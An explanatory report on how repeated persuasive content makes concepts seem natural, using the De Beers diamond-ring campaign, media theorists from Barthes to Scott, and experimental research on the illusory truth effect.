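# How repeated persuasive content makes concepts seem natural, and whether it bypasses critical evaluation

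## What does it mean for a concept to become natural, and what would it be to bypass evaluation?

Naturalisation is the process by which a contingent, human-made concept or arrangement comes to seem given, inevitable and not in need of justification. Something is contingent if it could have been otherwise, as the seven-day week could have been, since nothing in astronomy requires it. The idea belongs to media theory, where Roland Barthes and others argued that newspapers, films and advertisements make customs look natural. Psychologists have studied how repetition affects belief, mostly in laboratories and usually without using the word "naturalisation". Researchers still disagree about whether repeated content can make concepts seem natural and, if it can, whether it bypasses people's critical judgement or works through it.

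### The diamond engagement ring

The sales campaign behind the diamond engagement ring is unusually well documented. In September 1938 Harry Oppenheimer, whose family controlled the diamond cartel De Beers, travelled to New York to see the president of N. W. Ayer, a leading advertising agency. Diamond prices had fallen around the world, and Ayer's staff soon found that the weight of diamonds sold in the United States had halved since 1919. *Have You Ever Tried to Sell a Diamond?* (Epstein, 1982) quotes the agency's memos about its campaign. Ayer placed magazine advertisements, supplied newspapers with descriptions of film stars' diamonds, commissioned portraits of engaged socialites and sent lecturers into high schools. One lecturer, Gladys Babson Hannaford, gave hundreds of talks a year as the "Diamond Lady" (Blakemore, 2024, *The history of diamond engagement rings*). Ayer's 1947 strategy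 plan set the goal of making the ring "a psychological necessity", and that year the copywriter Frances Gerety wrote the line "A Diamond Is Forever" (Sullivan, 2013, *How Diamonds Became Forever*). By the end of the 1950s, the agency told De Beers that "virtually everyone" in the new generation thought a diamond necessary to an engagement, and that couples who could not afford one put off the purchase rather than go without.

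The share of American brides with a diamond ring is usually said to have risen from 10% to 80%. Cahn and Mahoney (2023), in *Broken Engagement?*, date these figures to 1940 and 1990. *American Weddings*, a retrospective in the jewellery trade magazine JCK, puts the share at 80% by 1959 and warns that the statistics "vary widely". The 10% figure is less reliable. The Saturday Evening Post's *Common Threads* (2024) applies it to gemstones in brides' rings in the years before the First World War, while PhillyVoice applies it to all engagement rings before the Second. Writers are probably copying the number from one another, since it stays the same while its date and denominator change. The share certainly rose, but nobody seems to know precisely by how much.

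Ayer also built on an existing link between diamonds and engagement. Epstein reports that in 1938 about three quarters of the cartel's diamonds already went into American engagement rings, though most brides may not have had a diamond. Oppenheimer wanted Americans to buy more expensive ones.

### Brinig's rival explanation

In *Rings and Promises*, the law professor Margaret Brinig (1990) argues that changes in the law, rather than advertising, led couples to adopt expensive engagement rings. Until the 1930s, a woman in nearly every state could sue a fiancé who broke off their engagement for breach of promise, and recover her expenses as well as damages for humiliation and lost prospects. Custom expected a woman to stay a virgin until her engagement, and nearly half of engaged women then slept with their fiancés, so a broken engagement could make it much harder for a woman to marry anyone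 else. Indiana and six other states abolished the suit in 1935, and sixteen states had done so by 1945. Brinig argues that couples needed a substitute and found it in the ring, which worked like a deposit that a man forfeited if he broke off the engagement.

Brinig tested this on yearly imports of gem diamonds, because no jeweller had kept records of engagement rings. She analysed several possible causes of changes in imports at once, including the share of Americans living in states without the suit, the number of people of marriageable age, the price of diamonds, the war, and whether De Beers was advertising. Repeal was the strongest predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.52. Advertising had a coefficient of about −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Brinig also points out that the market began to grow in 1935, four years before the national campaign.

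The argument is ingenious, but the data are thin. Brinig had fewer than thirty annual figures, with gaps at 1939, when the campaign began, and at 1943, 1945 and 1947. De Beers's spending was also unavailable, so the analysis recorded only whether there was advertising in a given year, and the early campaign's $200,000 a year was treated the same as the million-dollar campaign of 1951. Repeal spread between 1935 and 1945, and advertising began in 1939 and continued, so their effects are very hard to separate using one country's history.

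The timing is also less clear than it looks. Alex Mayyasi, writing for Priceonomics, dates the upturn in diamond sales to 1933–34, before both the 1935 repeals and the advertisements. Ayer, however, told De Beers that retail sales had been falling until 1938. Mayyasi also doubts that Americans would have changed their habits within a few years over a lawsuit that hardly anyone still brought.

One of Brinig's results is more favorable to the advertisers than the headline finding. Advertising has a clear positive effect in the part of the analysis that explains price. Oppenheimer had hired Ayer to get Americans to pay more for diamonds. A campaign could succeed at that with almost no effect on imports, which are measured in carats.

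The two explanations may also share a cause. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Engagement Ring Has a Thorny Legal History* (2024), legislatures dropped the suits because morals and norms were changing, and the same changes could have altered what couples wanted from a ring. Repeal also had its own publicity campaign, in which newspapers called the suits a racket and the women who brought them "gold-diggers" (Smithsonian Magazine). So even if Brinig is right about the law, repeated content may have helped change it.

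Comparing ring sales in states that repealed early with sales in states that did not could settle the matter, since both had the same national advertising. Brinig looked for sales figures by state, but the industry had none.

Evidence from abroad helps a little. De Beers took the campaign to Japan in 1967, when just under 5% of engaged women received a diamond ring. Epstein reports that 27% did in 1972, and that about 60% of brides wore diamonds by 1981. American statutes cannot explain that rise. But De Beers failed to create the same custom in Brazil, Germany, Austria or Italy, so any effect advertising had in Japan depended partly on local conditions. *Why a Diamond Means Forever* (Pequignot, 2019), a history based on Ayer's records, similarly argues that the campaigns worked in the United States because the agency kept adapting them to changes in the economy, courtship and marriage. That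 seems about right, and it means that a before-and-after figure cannot show how much of a change in custom the content produced.

### Telling naturalisation apart from its neighbours

Even if advertising was the main reason the ring became popular, it would not follow that Americans came to see it as natural. They might only have changed their minds, or bought what their friends were buying.

Persuasion is a change of opinion. If an advertisement persuades a man to buy a diamond instead of a sapphire, he knows he had a choice and can say which he used to prefer. When a concept has become natural, however, people no longer experience it as one option among others.

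Normalisation happens when a practice becomes common or people stop objecting to it. The Japanese diamond campaign shows how far this can go without naturalisation. Its advertisements presented the diamond as a break with tradition by showing women with Western features, in European clothes, yachting and camping. By 1981 most brides had one, and many presumably knew it was a foreign novelty.

Justified agreement is the hardest case to distinguish from naturalisation, because the two look the same from the outside. Nobody demands an argument for keeping sewage out of drinking water, and hardly anyone proposes the alternative. But there are good reasons for the practice, and people can give or find them when asked, so their acceptance would survive a challenge. A naturalised custom may also be worth keeping, even if the people who follow it have never considered why.

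Three signs could make naturalisation measurable.

The first is that people cannot name alternatives. A researcher could test this by asking how a couple might mark an engagement and counting the answers that involve no diamond. Rochester Institute of Technology's *Be Mine?* describes a similar survey of 459 students, in which 45% of the women said they would consider something other than a diamond ring, such as a holiday or furniture. But the researchers suggested the alternatives, so the result shows that students were willing to consider other options, not whether they would have thought of any unprompted.

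The second sign is that people explain the arrangement by its inherent nature. One person might say that engagement rings have diamonds because diamonds last, as love should, which is more or less what Hannaford told students. Another might say it's because a mining cartel needed customers. Both can be sincere, but only the first explains the custom by a property of diamonds.

Third, people ask for more justification for changing the arrangement than for keeping it. For example, they might expect a couple to explain not having a ring, but not to explain having one.

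Each sign can have an innocent explanation. People may name no alternatives because they are in a hurry, and some arrangements really do follow from the nature of things. Asking for more reasons to change than to stay put can be prudent when change is expensive or disruptive. The signs are therefore the strongest evidence when they appear together, when the arrangement could clearly have been different, and when they grow stronger over time. Nobody asked Americans such questions in both 1938 and 1958. The closest evidence is Ayer's remark that everyone now considered the ring a necessity, but Ayer was writing to the client who paid for the campaign.

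### Deliberate evaluation and the ways round it

The two explanations of the ring also differ over what people were thinking. In Brinig's account, couples sensibly use a costly ring to cover a risk to the woman that the law no longer covers. If the custom spread this way, people evaluated it and accepted it. The advertisers' account also leaves room for reasoning, because once a man believes that his fiancée and her family expect a diamond, he has a good reason to buy one, wherever the expectation came from. The rise in sales could therefore have involved a great deal of thought or none.

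Deliberate evaluation means making an effort to check a claim or concept against reasons, evidence and alternatives. The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in 1986, is a standard account of when people do this. "Elaboration" is their term for thinking about the substance of a message by recalling what one knows, testing the arguments and coming up with objections. People who have both the motive and the ability to do this take the "central route", where the merits of the arguments decide whether they change their minds. People who are tired, distracted or indifferent take the "peripheral route", where cues such as an attractive speaker or the sheer number of arguments have more influence.

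The routes are two ends of a scale, and experimenters find where a group falls on it by giving some people strong arguments for a conclusion and others weak arguments for the same conclusion. If the weak arguments persuade just as well, people were not elaborating much. The model also predicts that opinions formed by the central route last longer and resist attack better. This is hard to reconcile with the view that naturalised ideas are both unexamined and very durable, unless something such as constant repetition sustains them.

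A newspaper item about a film star's diamond contains no argument, so it belongs near the peripheral end, but some of its readers were still elaborating. In its 1951 review, Ayer complained of prosperous brides who wanted to be different and of poorer couples who wanted more to show for their money than a small stone.

The model only partly fits this question, because it describes how people respond to a message that takes a position. Someone may think hard about the position and never notice the concepts that came with it. The peripheral route can also be sensible. Taking a doctor's word, for example, is a shortcut, and usually a good one.

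Bypass is influence without deliberate evaluation, whether or not the result is a mistake. This report distinguishes four routes, using its own working division, not a standard scheme in psychology.

- The content is never stated: an advertisement asks how large her diamond should be, and so takes for granted that she will have one.
- The content is stated but not checked: a student hears in a lecture that diamonds are rare and never looks up how many the mines produce.
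- The content is judged by its familiarity: a man has heard so often that a ring should cost three months' pay that the rule sounds right to him (psychologists call the general tendency the illusory truth effect).
- The content is judged against too few alternatives: a couple spend weeks comparing round stones with square ones and never consider having no ring.

That couple are evaluating all the time, and carefully, but they don't notice the concept that set up the comparison. A test that measured only how hard people were thinking would miss their case.

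### How to read effect sizes

Experiments on these questions use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the group's average. Suppose two groups rate, from 0 to 10, how good a reason a couple would need for having no ring. One group has just read ten articles about weddings and averages 6. The other has read about gardening and averages 5. If the standard deviation in each group is 2, the effect is (6 − 5) ÷ 2 = 0.5 SD. Papers report this as d = 0.5, or as g when they correct for small samples.

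If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 puts the average wedding reader above about 69% of the gardening readers. At 0.2 the figure is 58%, and at 0.8 it is 79%. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels don't reflect how long an effect lasts or how many people it reaches. The effect size also depends on how spread out the scores are. If the standard deviation had been 4, the same one-point difference would have been an effect of only 0.25.

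Brinig's 0.52 is also in standard deviations, but it means that when the repeal measure rises by one standard deviation, diamond imports rise by about half a standard deviation, other things equal. It is not comparable to a d of 0.5 from an experiment, which measures the difference between two groups of people.

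## How do media theorists say that culture comes to look like nature?

The theory of naturalisation comes from writers who studied magazine covers, television news and village customs closely, and tried to explain why people so rarely questioned the ideas in them. These writers ran no experiments and reported no effect sizes.

The best known of these theorists is the French critic Roland Barthes, who wrote monthly essays on French daily life between 1954 and 1956. Simón (2017), in *Uno no es nunca propietario de un lenguaje*, quotes Barthes as saying that he was impatient with how the press, art and common sense presented a historical reality as natural. Barthes set out his theory last, in *Myth Today* (Barthes, 1984), an afterword he wrote in 1956 that was later translated into English.

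### One sign on top of another

Barthes borrows the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's idea that a sign has two parts. The signifier is whatever carries the meaning, such as a sound or an object, and the signified is the idea it conveys. If a man gives roses to show his passion, the roses are the signifier and the passion is the signified. Each can exist without the other, but together they make a third thing, the sign, which is roses that mean passion.

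A myth, in Barthes's sense, is a sign built from another complete sign. His simplest example is a sentence in a school Latin grammar, *quia ego nominor leo*, "because my name is lion". It comes from a fable in which a lion explains why it will keep the whole of a kill. But the pupil understands that the sentence is in the book to show how a predicate agrees with its subject, and pays little attention to what it says about the lion. The whole sentence, including its meaning, has become the signifier of a grammar rule.

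The essay's most famous example, which works the same way, is a cover of the magazine *Paris-Match* that Barthes is handed at the barber's. It shows a young Black man in French uniform saluting, with his eyes raised, probably towards the flag. Barthes sees at once that the picture also means that France is a great empire, that its sons of every colour serve it faithfully, and that this soldier's zeal is the best answer to critics of colonialism.

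| Level | Signifier | Signified | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Shapes and colours on the cover | A Black soldier giving the French salute | The sign, which Barthes calls the "meaning" |
| Myth | That whole sign, which he now calls the "form" | The French empire as a fine thing that its subjects willingly serve (the "concept") | The "signification", which is the myth itself |

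Barthes calls the photograph "meaning" when it shows a particular person with a past, and "form" when it conveys the imperial message. The form doesn't need his biography, and too much of it would distract from the message, since a reader who learned how the young man came to enlist might start thinking about how France recruited in its colonies. Yet the person never disappears altogether, because his presence makes the picture look innocent. Barthes compares this to an alibi. If a critic objects to the imperial message, the editor can reply that the picture only shows a soldier saluting.

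### How history turns into nature

Barthes then raises an objection to his own theory. Readers who miss the empire in the photograph should be unaffected by it, and readers who notice it can treat it as a political claim and argue back, so a myth should fail either way.

He argues that readers notice the concept but don't take it as anybody's claim. The soldier's salute seems to show that the empire is great, as if the photograph were evidence. In Barthes's words, the message "is not read as a motive, but as a reason". Readers forget that France took its colonies at particular times and for particular purposes, and that it could have done otherwise, so the empire comes to seem natural.

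Barthes insists that the concept is in full view and that his theory needs no unconscious mind. This process most resembles influence by unstated content among the ways of bypassing deliberate evaluation, although here everyone can see the content.

Barthes's other main example is a July headline in *France-Soir* announcing the first signs of a fall in vegetable prices. The huge type and words such as "first" and "begins" suggest that the government has brought prices down. Two lines below, in small type, the paper adds that vegetables are in season. Barthes thinks this correction makes little difference, because a glance at the headline has already had its effect. He also claims that neither time nor knowledge makes a myth work better or worse. His only evidence for this strong claim about what readers remember is his own glance at a neighbour's newspaper.

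Barthes describes three ways of looking at the cover. An editor starts with the concept and searches for a picture to fit it. A critic sees how the editor has used the soldier, so the myth no longer works on the critic. An ordinary reader takes in soldier and empire together, and the myth works only on this reader. Barthes also lists habits of speech that protect myths from criticism. One, which he calls inoculation, is admitting a small fault in an institution, which makes a larger one easier to overlook. Another is saying "because that's how it is", as a parent does to a child who keeps asking why.

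### What repetition contributes

One concept can take any number of forms. Instead of the saluting soldier, *Paris-Match* could have printed a general pinning a medal on a one-armed Senegalese, or a nun handing tea to a bedridden Arab. Someone who might think nothing of one such picture may notice, after seeing dozens, that they all make the same point. Barthes's first point about repetition is therefore that it works against the myth, by letting the critic infer the intention behind the pictures.

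Later in the essay, Barthes argues that repetition has the opposite effect. The more widely a class spreads its picture of the world, the more natural that picture becomes. People meet the same norms in films, murder trials, recipes and remarks about the weather, and because the norms are everywhere, nobody can say where they came from. Simón traces this idea through Barthes's later books, which describe the stereotype as a word that people repeat without enthusiasm, as though it were natural and happened to suit every occasion.

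This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a myth takes full effect at a glance, because repetition would then add nothing. Perhaps people take in the message at a glance but forget that it had an author only after long repetition, though Barthes never says so.

He suggests that some kinds of repetition work better than others. He thought the communist cult of Stalin was a weak myth because it repeated one form like a litany, whereas middle-class myths kept appearing in new versions. This implies that an idea will come to seem more natural if people meet it in many forms than if they hear the same words repeatedly, which an experiment could test.

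### The class that goes unnamed

Barthes thought that most French myths served the bourgeoisie, the property-owning middle class. In economics, people openly called its system capitalism. In politics, the class's name was harder to find, since no party in parliament called itself bourgeois. In everyday culture the name disappeared, and the habits of the bourgeoisie passed for the habits of people in general. Barthes called this "ex-nomination", or un-naming. It makes a class's customs harder to criticise because there is no word for the class.

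Barthes's example is the big wedding, which began as a way for wealthy people to display their wealth. The press and popular fiction made it the wedding that poorer couples dreamed of. He thinks the un-naming is complete when a typist on twenty pounds a month recognises herself in it. Ayer's portraits of engaged socialites offered American readers much the same dream.

Barthes did not interview the people he thought myths influenced, such as typists. He admits that he had made no real study of how myths spread through society, and says that nobody could until there was a proper sociology of the press. His closest attempt is a remark that the legend of Minou Drouet, a child poet, moved from the weekly *L'Express* to *Paris-Match* and *Elle* and then to *France-Soir*. The essay describes well how a picture could make an empire look natural, but it does not establish how many people the picture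 affected or for how long.

### Gramsci on common sense

Barthes also says little about why people would accept an arrangement that harms them. Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist, had worked on that question in Mussolini's prisons about twenty years earlier. His answer was hegemony, in the sense that a ruling class leads the thinking of the classes below it and so can govern largely by consent. Lukes (2021), in *Power: A Radical View*, explains that Gramsci expected this to happen in civil society, outside the institutions of the state.

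In Gramsci's account, workers hold two sets of ideas. They can put the first into words, and they inherited it and absorbed it without criticism. The second shows in how they work and in their solidarity with other workers, but they can hardly express it. Lukes calls this second set "common sense", and Gramsci describes it as fragmentary and incoherent. In his notebooks, Gramsci often uses the term more loosely, for the whole jumble of everyday belief, with a core of "good sense" inside it.

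Barthes's reader doesn't criticise because he sees no claim to dispute, whereas Gramsci's worker has scattered grounds for complaint that nobody has combined into an argument. Gramsci expected political organisation to combine them, so he thought opponents could make an arrangement stop seeming natural.

### Did the workers ever believe it?

In *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980), the sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner attacked the idea that ruling-class beliefs keep subordinate classes quiet. They thought the whole tradition was explaining something that had not happened. Therborn sets out their case period by period in *The New Questions of Subjectivity*.

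In the Middle Ages, they argue, the Church never won over the peasantry. Religion mattered to landowners because Catholic family morality helped them control who inherited their land. In nineteenth-century Britain the middle class had a new philosophy, but working-class culture absorbed very little of it. Abercrombie and Turner pointed out in an earlier paper, summarised in *Ideology and Classes*, that the churches could hardly have used religion to pacify the working class, because workers did not attend. After the Second World War schools and mass media could finally reach everyone, but by then the ruling class no longer agreed on what to tell them.

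On this account, a dominant ideology mostly holds the dominant class together. Everyone else complies because they need wages, which the three, following Marx, call the "dull compulsion of economic relations". If that is right, compliance is not evidence of naturalisation, because someone who goes to work to feed his children doesn't need any beliefs about capitalism to do so.

Therborn, a Marxist sociologist who had just written a book on the same subject, accepts much of this. He agrees that rulers don't stay in power mainly because the ruled believe in their right to rule. But he objects that the three never showed that the Marxists they named held the theory they refuted. Louis Althusser, for example, had written explicitly that ruling ideas meet with resistance.

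His more important objection, under the heading *Conceptions of Subjectivity*, is that Abercrombie, Hill and Turner treat ideology as a set of beliefs about right and wrong, and so leave out what people think is possible. Someone who goes to work under dull compulsion still has some idea of whether life could be organised differently. Evidence that workers disliked their employers' morality does not show whether they could imagine doing without employers.

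A decade later, Stephen Hill wrote that Thatcherism in Britain, which was openly a movement for ideological renewal, also appeared to have challenged the book's conclusions.

### Hall's naturalised codes

Stuart Hall, a founder of British cultural studies, combined ideas from Barthes and Gramsci in a theory of television. In *Encoding/Decoding* (Hall, 1980), he argues that producers "encode" an event as a story, using the conventions of their trade, and viewers "decode" it using their own conventions, which do not necessarily match the producers'.

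People learn some codes so young, and share them so widely, that they stop looking like codes. A viewer who sees a cow on television feels that she is seeing a cow, though she is interpreting a flat image. For Hall, this ease shows how deep the habit is and how closely the producer's and viewer's codes match. Barthes had looked for ideology in the second layer of meaning, where a picture of a soldier stands for an empire. Hall adds that the literal layer also contains ideology, and that ideology is most firmly fixed where everyone accepts the literal meaning.

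Hall also explains how naturalisation could happen without anyone intending it. Broadcasters care about picture quality, good interviews and well-run debates, and they can be scrupulously neutral in handling all of these. But they interview politicians and generals far more often than other people, and it can be these interviewees who define what is going on. Hall calls a viewpoint hegemonic if it limits what people can think about some part of social life and seems natural or inevitable. Such a viewpoint is close to the beliefs about what is possible that Therborn found missing in Abercrombie, Hill and Turner.

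Viewers can respond from three positions. Suppose the news reports that everyone must accept lower pay to bring down inflation. A viewer in the dominant position agrees. One in the negotiated position agrees that the country needs restraint but still goes on strike for higher pay. One in the oppositional position takes "national interest" to mean "class interest". The negotiated position best explains how a concept could survive much criticism, because the striker makes an exception for himself without challenging the general idea.

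### What audiences made of the programmes

Hall called the three positions hypothetical and said that researchers should test them. His colleague David Morley did so in *The "Nationwide" Audience* (1980). He showed one of two recordings of *Nationwide*, a BBC current affairs programme, to each of 29 groups, including bank managers, apprentices, students and trade unionists, and recorded their discussions.

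All three positions appeared, but class did not predict them neatly. Apprentices tended to accept the programme's view, while shop stewards, who were also working class, rejected it. The most interesting group for a theory of naturalisation is the bank managers, who disliked the programme's chatty style but said very little about its economic assumptions. Morley took this as a sign that they shared those assumptions too fully to notice them. A group of Black students also said little, and there Morley concluded that the programme had no connection with their lives. Both readings are plausible, but they depend heavily on the interpreter, because silence can mean either complete agreement or complete indifference.

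Tamar Liebes and Elihu Katz did a similar study of the American soap opera *Dallas*, which critics accused of exporting American values. For *The Export of Meaning* (1990), they had small groups of friends watch an episode together and then retell it. The groups included Israeli Arabs, Moroccan Jews, recent Russian immigrants, kibbutz members, Americans and Japanese. Arab and Moroccan groups tended to retell the plot in order, Americans and kibbutz members talked about the characters' psychology, and the Russians looked for the message the producers wanted to convey. One Arab group remembered that a wife who left her husband had gone to her father's house, but in the episode she went to the house of her former lover's father.

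These studies are strong evidence against any theory in which a programme imposes one meaning on every viewer. They are weaker evidence against Hall, who had predicted that readings would differ. A viewer may also reject a message but still accept its assumptions. Liebes and Katz noticed that people who argued with the characters' morals were treating the characters as real, which gave the programme a different kind of influence over them. Morley later warned against overstating the power of active audiences, because a viewer who reinterprets a programme has far less power than a broadcaster who decides what millions will watch. Both studies recorded conversations after a single viewing, so they could not show the effects of watching similar programmes for years.

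### Bourdieu's doxa

In *Outline of a Theory of Practice* (1977), which draws on his fieldwork among the Kabyle of Algeria, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu uses the term doxa for the part of social life that people take so completely for granted that they have no opinion about it. Heterodoxy begins when someone puts an alternative into words, and orthodoxy is the defence of the old arrangement from then on.

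A couple who never think of marrying without a ring are in a state of doxa. If a friend asks why anyone needs one, the friend is expressing a heterodox view, and a jeweller who replies with reasons is defending an orthodoxy. Even if the jeweller wins the argument, people now have to justify the ring. This distinction between doxa and orthodoxy makes Bourdieu's scheme more precise than Barthes's. It also means that a loud campaign for a custom may be a sign that the custom no longer seems natural, or does not yet.

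Bourdieu's explanation rests on upbringing much more than on media. People grow up among certain houses, clothes, manners and divisions of labour, and acquire what he calls a habitus, a set of lasting dispositions that shape how they stand, speak and judge. Because their habits fit the world that produced them, that world seems self-evident. Lukes quotes his view that the legitimacy of the social order does not come from deliberate propaganda. Criticism fails because disadvantaged people judge their position with categories that favour those above them. On this view, a woman would learn what an engagement is from years of seeing rings on her mother's and aunts' hands, much more than from magazine advertisements.

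Lukes admires Bourdieu's case studies but doubts that the theory explains them. The claim that society "inscribes" itself in the body may be only a metaphor. The philosopher Jon Elster had already objected to Bourdieu's "unconscious strategies", because it is unclear who is supposed to do the planning. Lukes adds that decades of feminism have probably changed how young women use and think about their bodies, which would be surprising if early habits were as hard to shift as Bourdieu believed. Bourdieu's own political campaigning is also difficult to reconcile with that belief.

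### Scott's thick and thin versions

The political scientist James C. Scott doubted that the silence was real. From 1978 to 1980 he studied a Malaysian rice-farming village of about seventy households that he called Sedaka. Combine harvesters had arrived in 1976 and eliminated two thirds of the paid work open to smallholders and landless labourers. Scott reports in *Weapons of the Weak* that poor villagers were careful to conform in front of the rich, but among themselves they gossiped, invented rude nicknames and attacked the character of richer neighbours. Villagers also handed over only a small fraction of the official Islamic tithe on rice.

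Scott built a general theory on this in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009) summarises its main distinction, between the "public transcript", which is how subordinates behave in front of the powerful, and the "hidden transcript", which is what they say when the powerful are absent. Historians and sociologists mostly see the public transcript, so they mistake subordinates' performance for their beliefs.

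The book distinguishes two theories of false consciousness. In the thick version, people come to believe in the values that justify their subordination. In the thin version, they only think the social order is natural and inevitable, and resign themselves to it. Naturalisation requires only the thin version, which is also much harder to refute.

Scott rejects both versions. He answers the thick version with the hidden transcripts of slaves, serfs and untouchables, which are full of anger and mockery. He allows exceptions, such as when the young submit to elders whose place they will one day take, or when rulers keep people isolated and under constant watch. He answers the thin version by arguing that people with no knowledge of any other society have still imagined one, in carnivals where servants play masters and in prophecies of a world without ranks. They have also rebelled when they had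 almost no chance of winning, which would be strange if they thought the order could not change. And people can resent what they regard as inevitable, so resignation is not approval. Chantraine (2008), in *Dans le dos du pouvoir*, describes this as power's recurrent failure to naturalise inequality.

The political theorist Timothy Mitchell replied in 1990 that Scott had found hegemony but failed to recognise it. According to a reader's comment on *Analyzing peasant consciousness*, Mitchell argued that the peasants limited themselves to small acts of resistance because they believed their exploitation was inevitable, and that this belief is what hegemony means. Scott's description of Sedaka gives Mitchell some support. He writes that rich and poor there shared a worldview and disputed facts, such as who was really rich and who was stingy, more than values. Calling a landowner stingy takes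 for granted that there will be landowners and that they ought to be generous, though it may also have been the only complaint a poor villager could safely make.

Lukes offers stronger evidence that deprivation can change what people notice. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, a survey asked widows and widowers about their health. The economist Amartya Sen reports that 48.5% of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although women were worse off in health and nutrition. Lukes also cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's account of a woman who did heavy labour at a brick kiln, where women could never learn skilled work or be promoted, and who regarded this as normal. Scott could answer that a widow talking to an official interviewer was giving a public performance, which the figures alone cannot rule out.

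### What can be tested

A researcher could settle part of this last dispute by asking people whether an arrangement is fair and, separately, whether it could be different. The thick theory predicts that they will call it fair, while the thin theory predicts only that they will struggle to describe an alternative, which is also a sign of naturalisation. Asking the same people in public and again in private would test Scott's claim that much of what looks like belief is caution.

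If Barthes is right about the magazine cover and the vegetable prices, a photograph should shift the views of readers who would dispute the same message in a sentence, and readers should still credit the government for the prices after reading the small type. Cultivation research studies effects that build up over years by comparing people who watch a lot of television with people who watch little.

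Nussbaum reports that in women's development groups in Andhra Pradesh, traditions of deference that had once seemed good to the members quickly stopped seeming so. This is close to a natural test of whether people keep deferring once they see alternatives, and it suggests that the women's earlier acceptance depended on a lack of options. But women who already had doubts may have been the most likely to join, so a comparison group would strengthen the case.

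Other parts of the theory are interpretation. A survey could measure how many readers saw the empire in the soldier's salute, but not whether the picture "really" meant the empire. Barthes also makes his theory very difficult to refute by saying that myth can absorb any resistance to it. If silence shows that a myth is working and open criticism is treated as inoculation, no observation could be evidence against the theory.

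The idea of "real interests" raises a similar difficulty. Lukes argues that anyone who says power has shaped people's desires must judge those desires from outside, and he proposes to identify real interests by what people would choose if they were relatively free of that power. He concedes that this test will not always give an answer, and one of his examples is a fundamentalist Christian who refuses life-saving treatment for fear of damnation. Researchers can find out how firmly such a person holds the belief and where it came from, but they cannot measure whether her real interest is her health or her salvation.

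## What does repetition do to judgements of truth?

People find a statement more believable when they have come across it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and it is narrower than Barthes's idea that repetition makes concepts seem natural. The effect is among the most reliable findings in cognitive psychology, but it is fairly small and depends heavily on what people were doing when they first read the statement.

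### The standard experiment

Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino were the first to report, in 1977, that repetition makes statements seem more true. They asked people to rate how true a set of plausible but obscure statements were, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"). The same people came back for two more sessions, weeks apart, in which half the statements were repeated from earlier. Ratings of the repeated statements rose with each session, as much for false statements as for true ones, according to Hassan and Barber's *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (2021).

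*A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* (Zajdler and Schnuerch, 2026) describes the three phases that most later experiments have. In the exposure phase, people read a list of statements or do an easy task with them, such as rating how interesting they are. The second phase is a delay of a few minutes to several weeks. In the third, people rate the truth of a longer list, half of it old statements and half new. The effect is the average rating of the old statements minus the average rating of the new ones.

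Researchers usually pick statements that hardly anyone knows to be true or false. They also vary which statements participants read beforehand, so that a statement repeated for one participant is new to another. Any difference in average truth ratings between repeated and new statements should then come from the earlier reading, not from the statements themselves.

Lesche and Stump (2026), in *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, pooled the raw answers from 59 studies. Among the 8,309 people who had used rating scales, having read a statement before raised its truth rating by about 8% of the scale. The size of the effect varied more between people than between statements or experiments. If the effect follows a bell curve across people, this variation implies that about one person in five shows no effect or rates repeated statements as less true. Nobody has found a trait that reliably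 identifies these people, and Zajdler and Schnuerch suspect that many experiments measure individuals too crudely to detect one.

### Two explanations

Repetition increases processing fluency, the felt ease with which people take in information. According to the fluency account, people have learned from experience that statements they take in easily tend to be true, so they mistake the ease that comes from repetition for a sign of truth.

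Some of the best evidence for this account comes from experiments without repetition. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which people rated statements as truer when the print was easy to read or the speaker was easy to understand. *The face of illusory truth* reports that people were less likely to call a statement true when the muscle that draws the eyebrows into a frown was more active. This fits the idea that a feeling of ease or difficulty guides the judgement, although people may also frown because they already doubt what they are reading.

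The psychologists Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom proposed the referential theory, which explains the effect of repetition by links in memory. Someone who reads that a giraffe's pregnancy lasts 425 days already has some notion of giraffes, pregnancy and length of time, but has probably never connected them in this way. The first reading links them. At the second reading the links already exist, so the statement fits together better in memory, and people take this coherence as a sign of truth. In this theory, the ease of the second reading is a by-product of the links.

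The accounts overlap a good deal but differ in emphasis. If the effect comes from ease, anything that makes a statement easier to take in should make it seem truer. The effect should weaken as the ease wears off, or if people realise that the statement feels easy only because they have just read it. If the effect comes from links in memory, the meaning has to stay the same, so a paraphrase should work about as well as an exact repetition, while a sentence that uses the same words to say something inconsistent should seem no truer. Supporters of the fluency account can also explain an effect of paraphrase, however, because an idea can become easier to grasp even when the wording changes.

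Repetition has a similar effect on liking. In the 1960s the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed that people come to like unfamiliar things, such as meaningless words, simply by seeing them repeatedly. He called this the mere exposure effect, and many psychologists also attribute it to fluency. A meta-analysis that Hassan and Barber cite found that liking rises for about 62 exposures and then falls.

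### How large the effect is, and when it changes

The best estimate of the effect's size comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), which combined 366 results from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which often happens when researchers don't publish small studies with disappointing results. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimated an average effect of g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). A 2010 meta-analysis had put it at about 0.5.

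To calculate the new figure, Ye and colleagues had to estimate missing standard deviations for more than a third of the results, and different assumptions gave averages from 0.35 to 0.44. Almost all the studies came from Europe and North America.

The average conceals large differences between types of study:

| Type of study | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
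| People first read or heard the statements passively | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| People first did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| People first judged whether the statements were true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| Trivia and other plain statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 | 12 |
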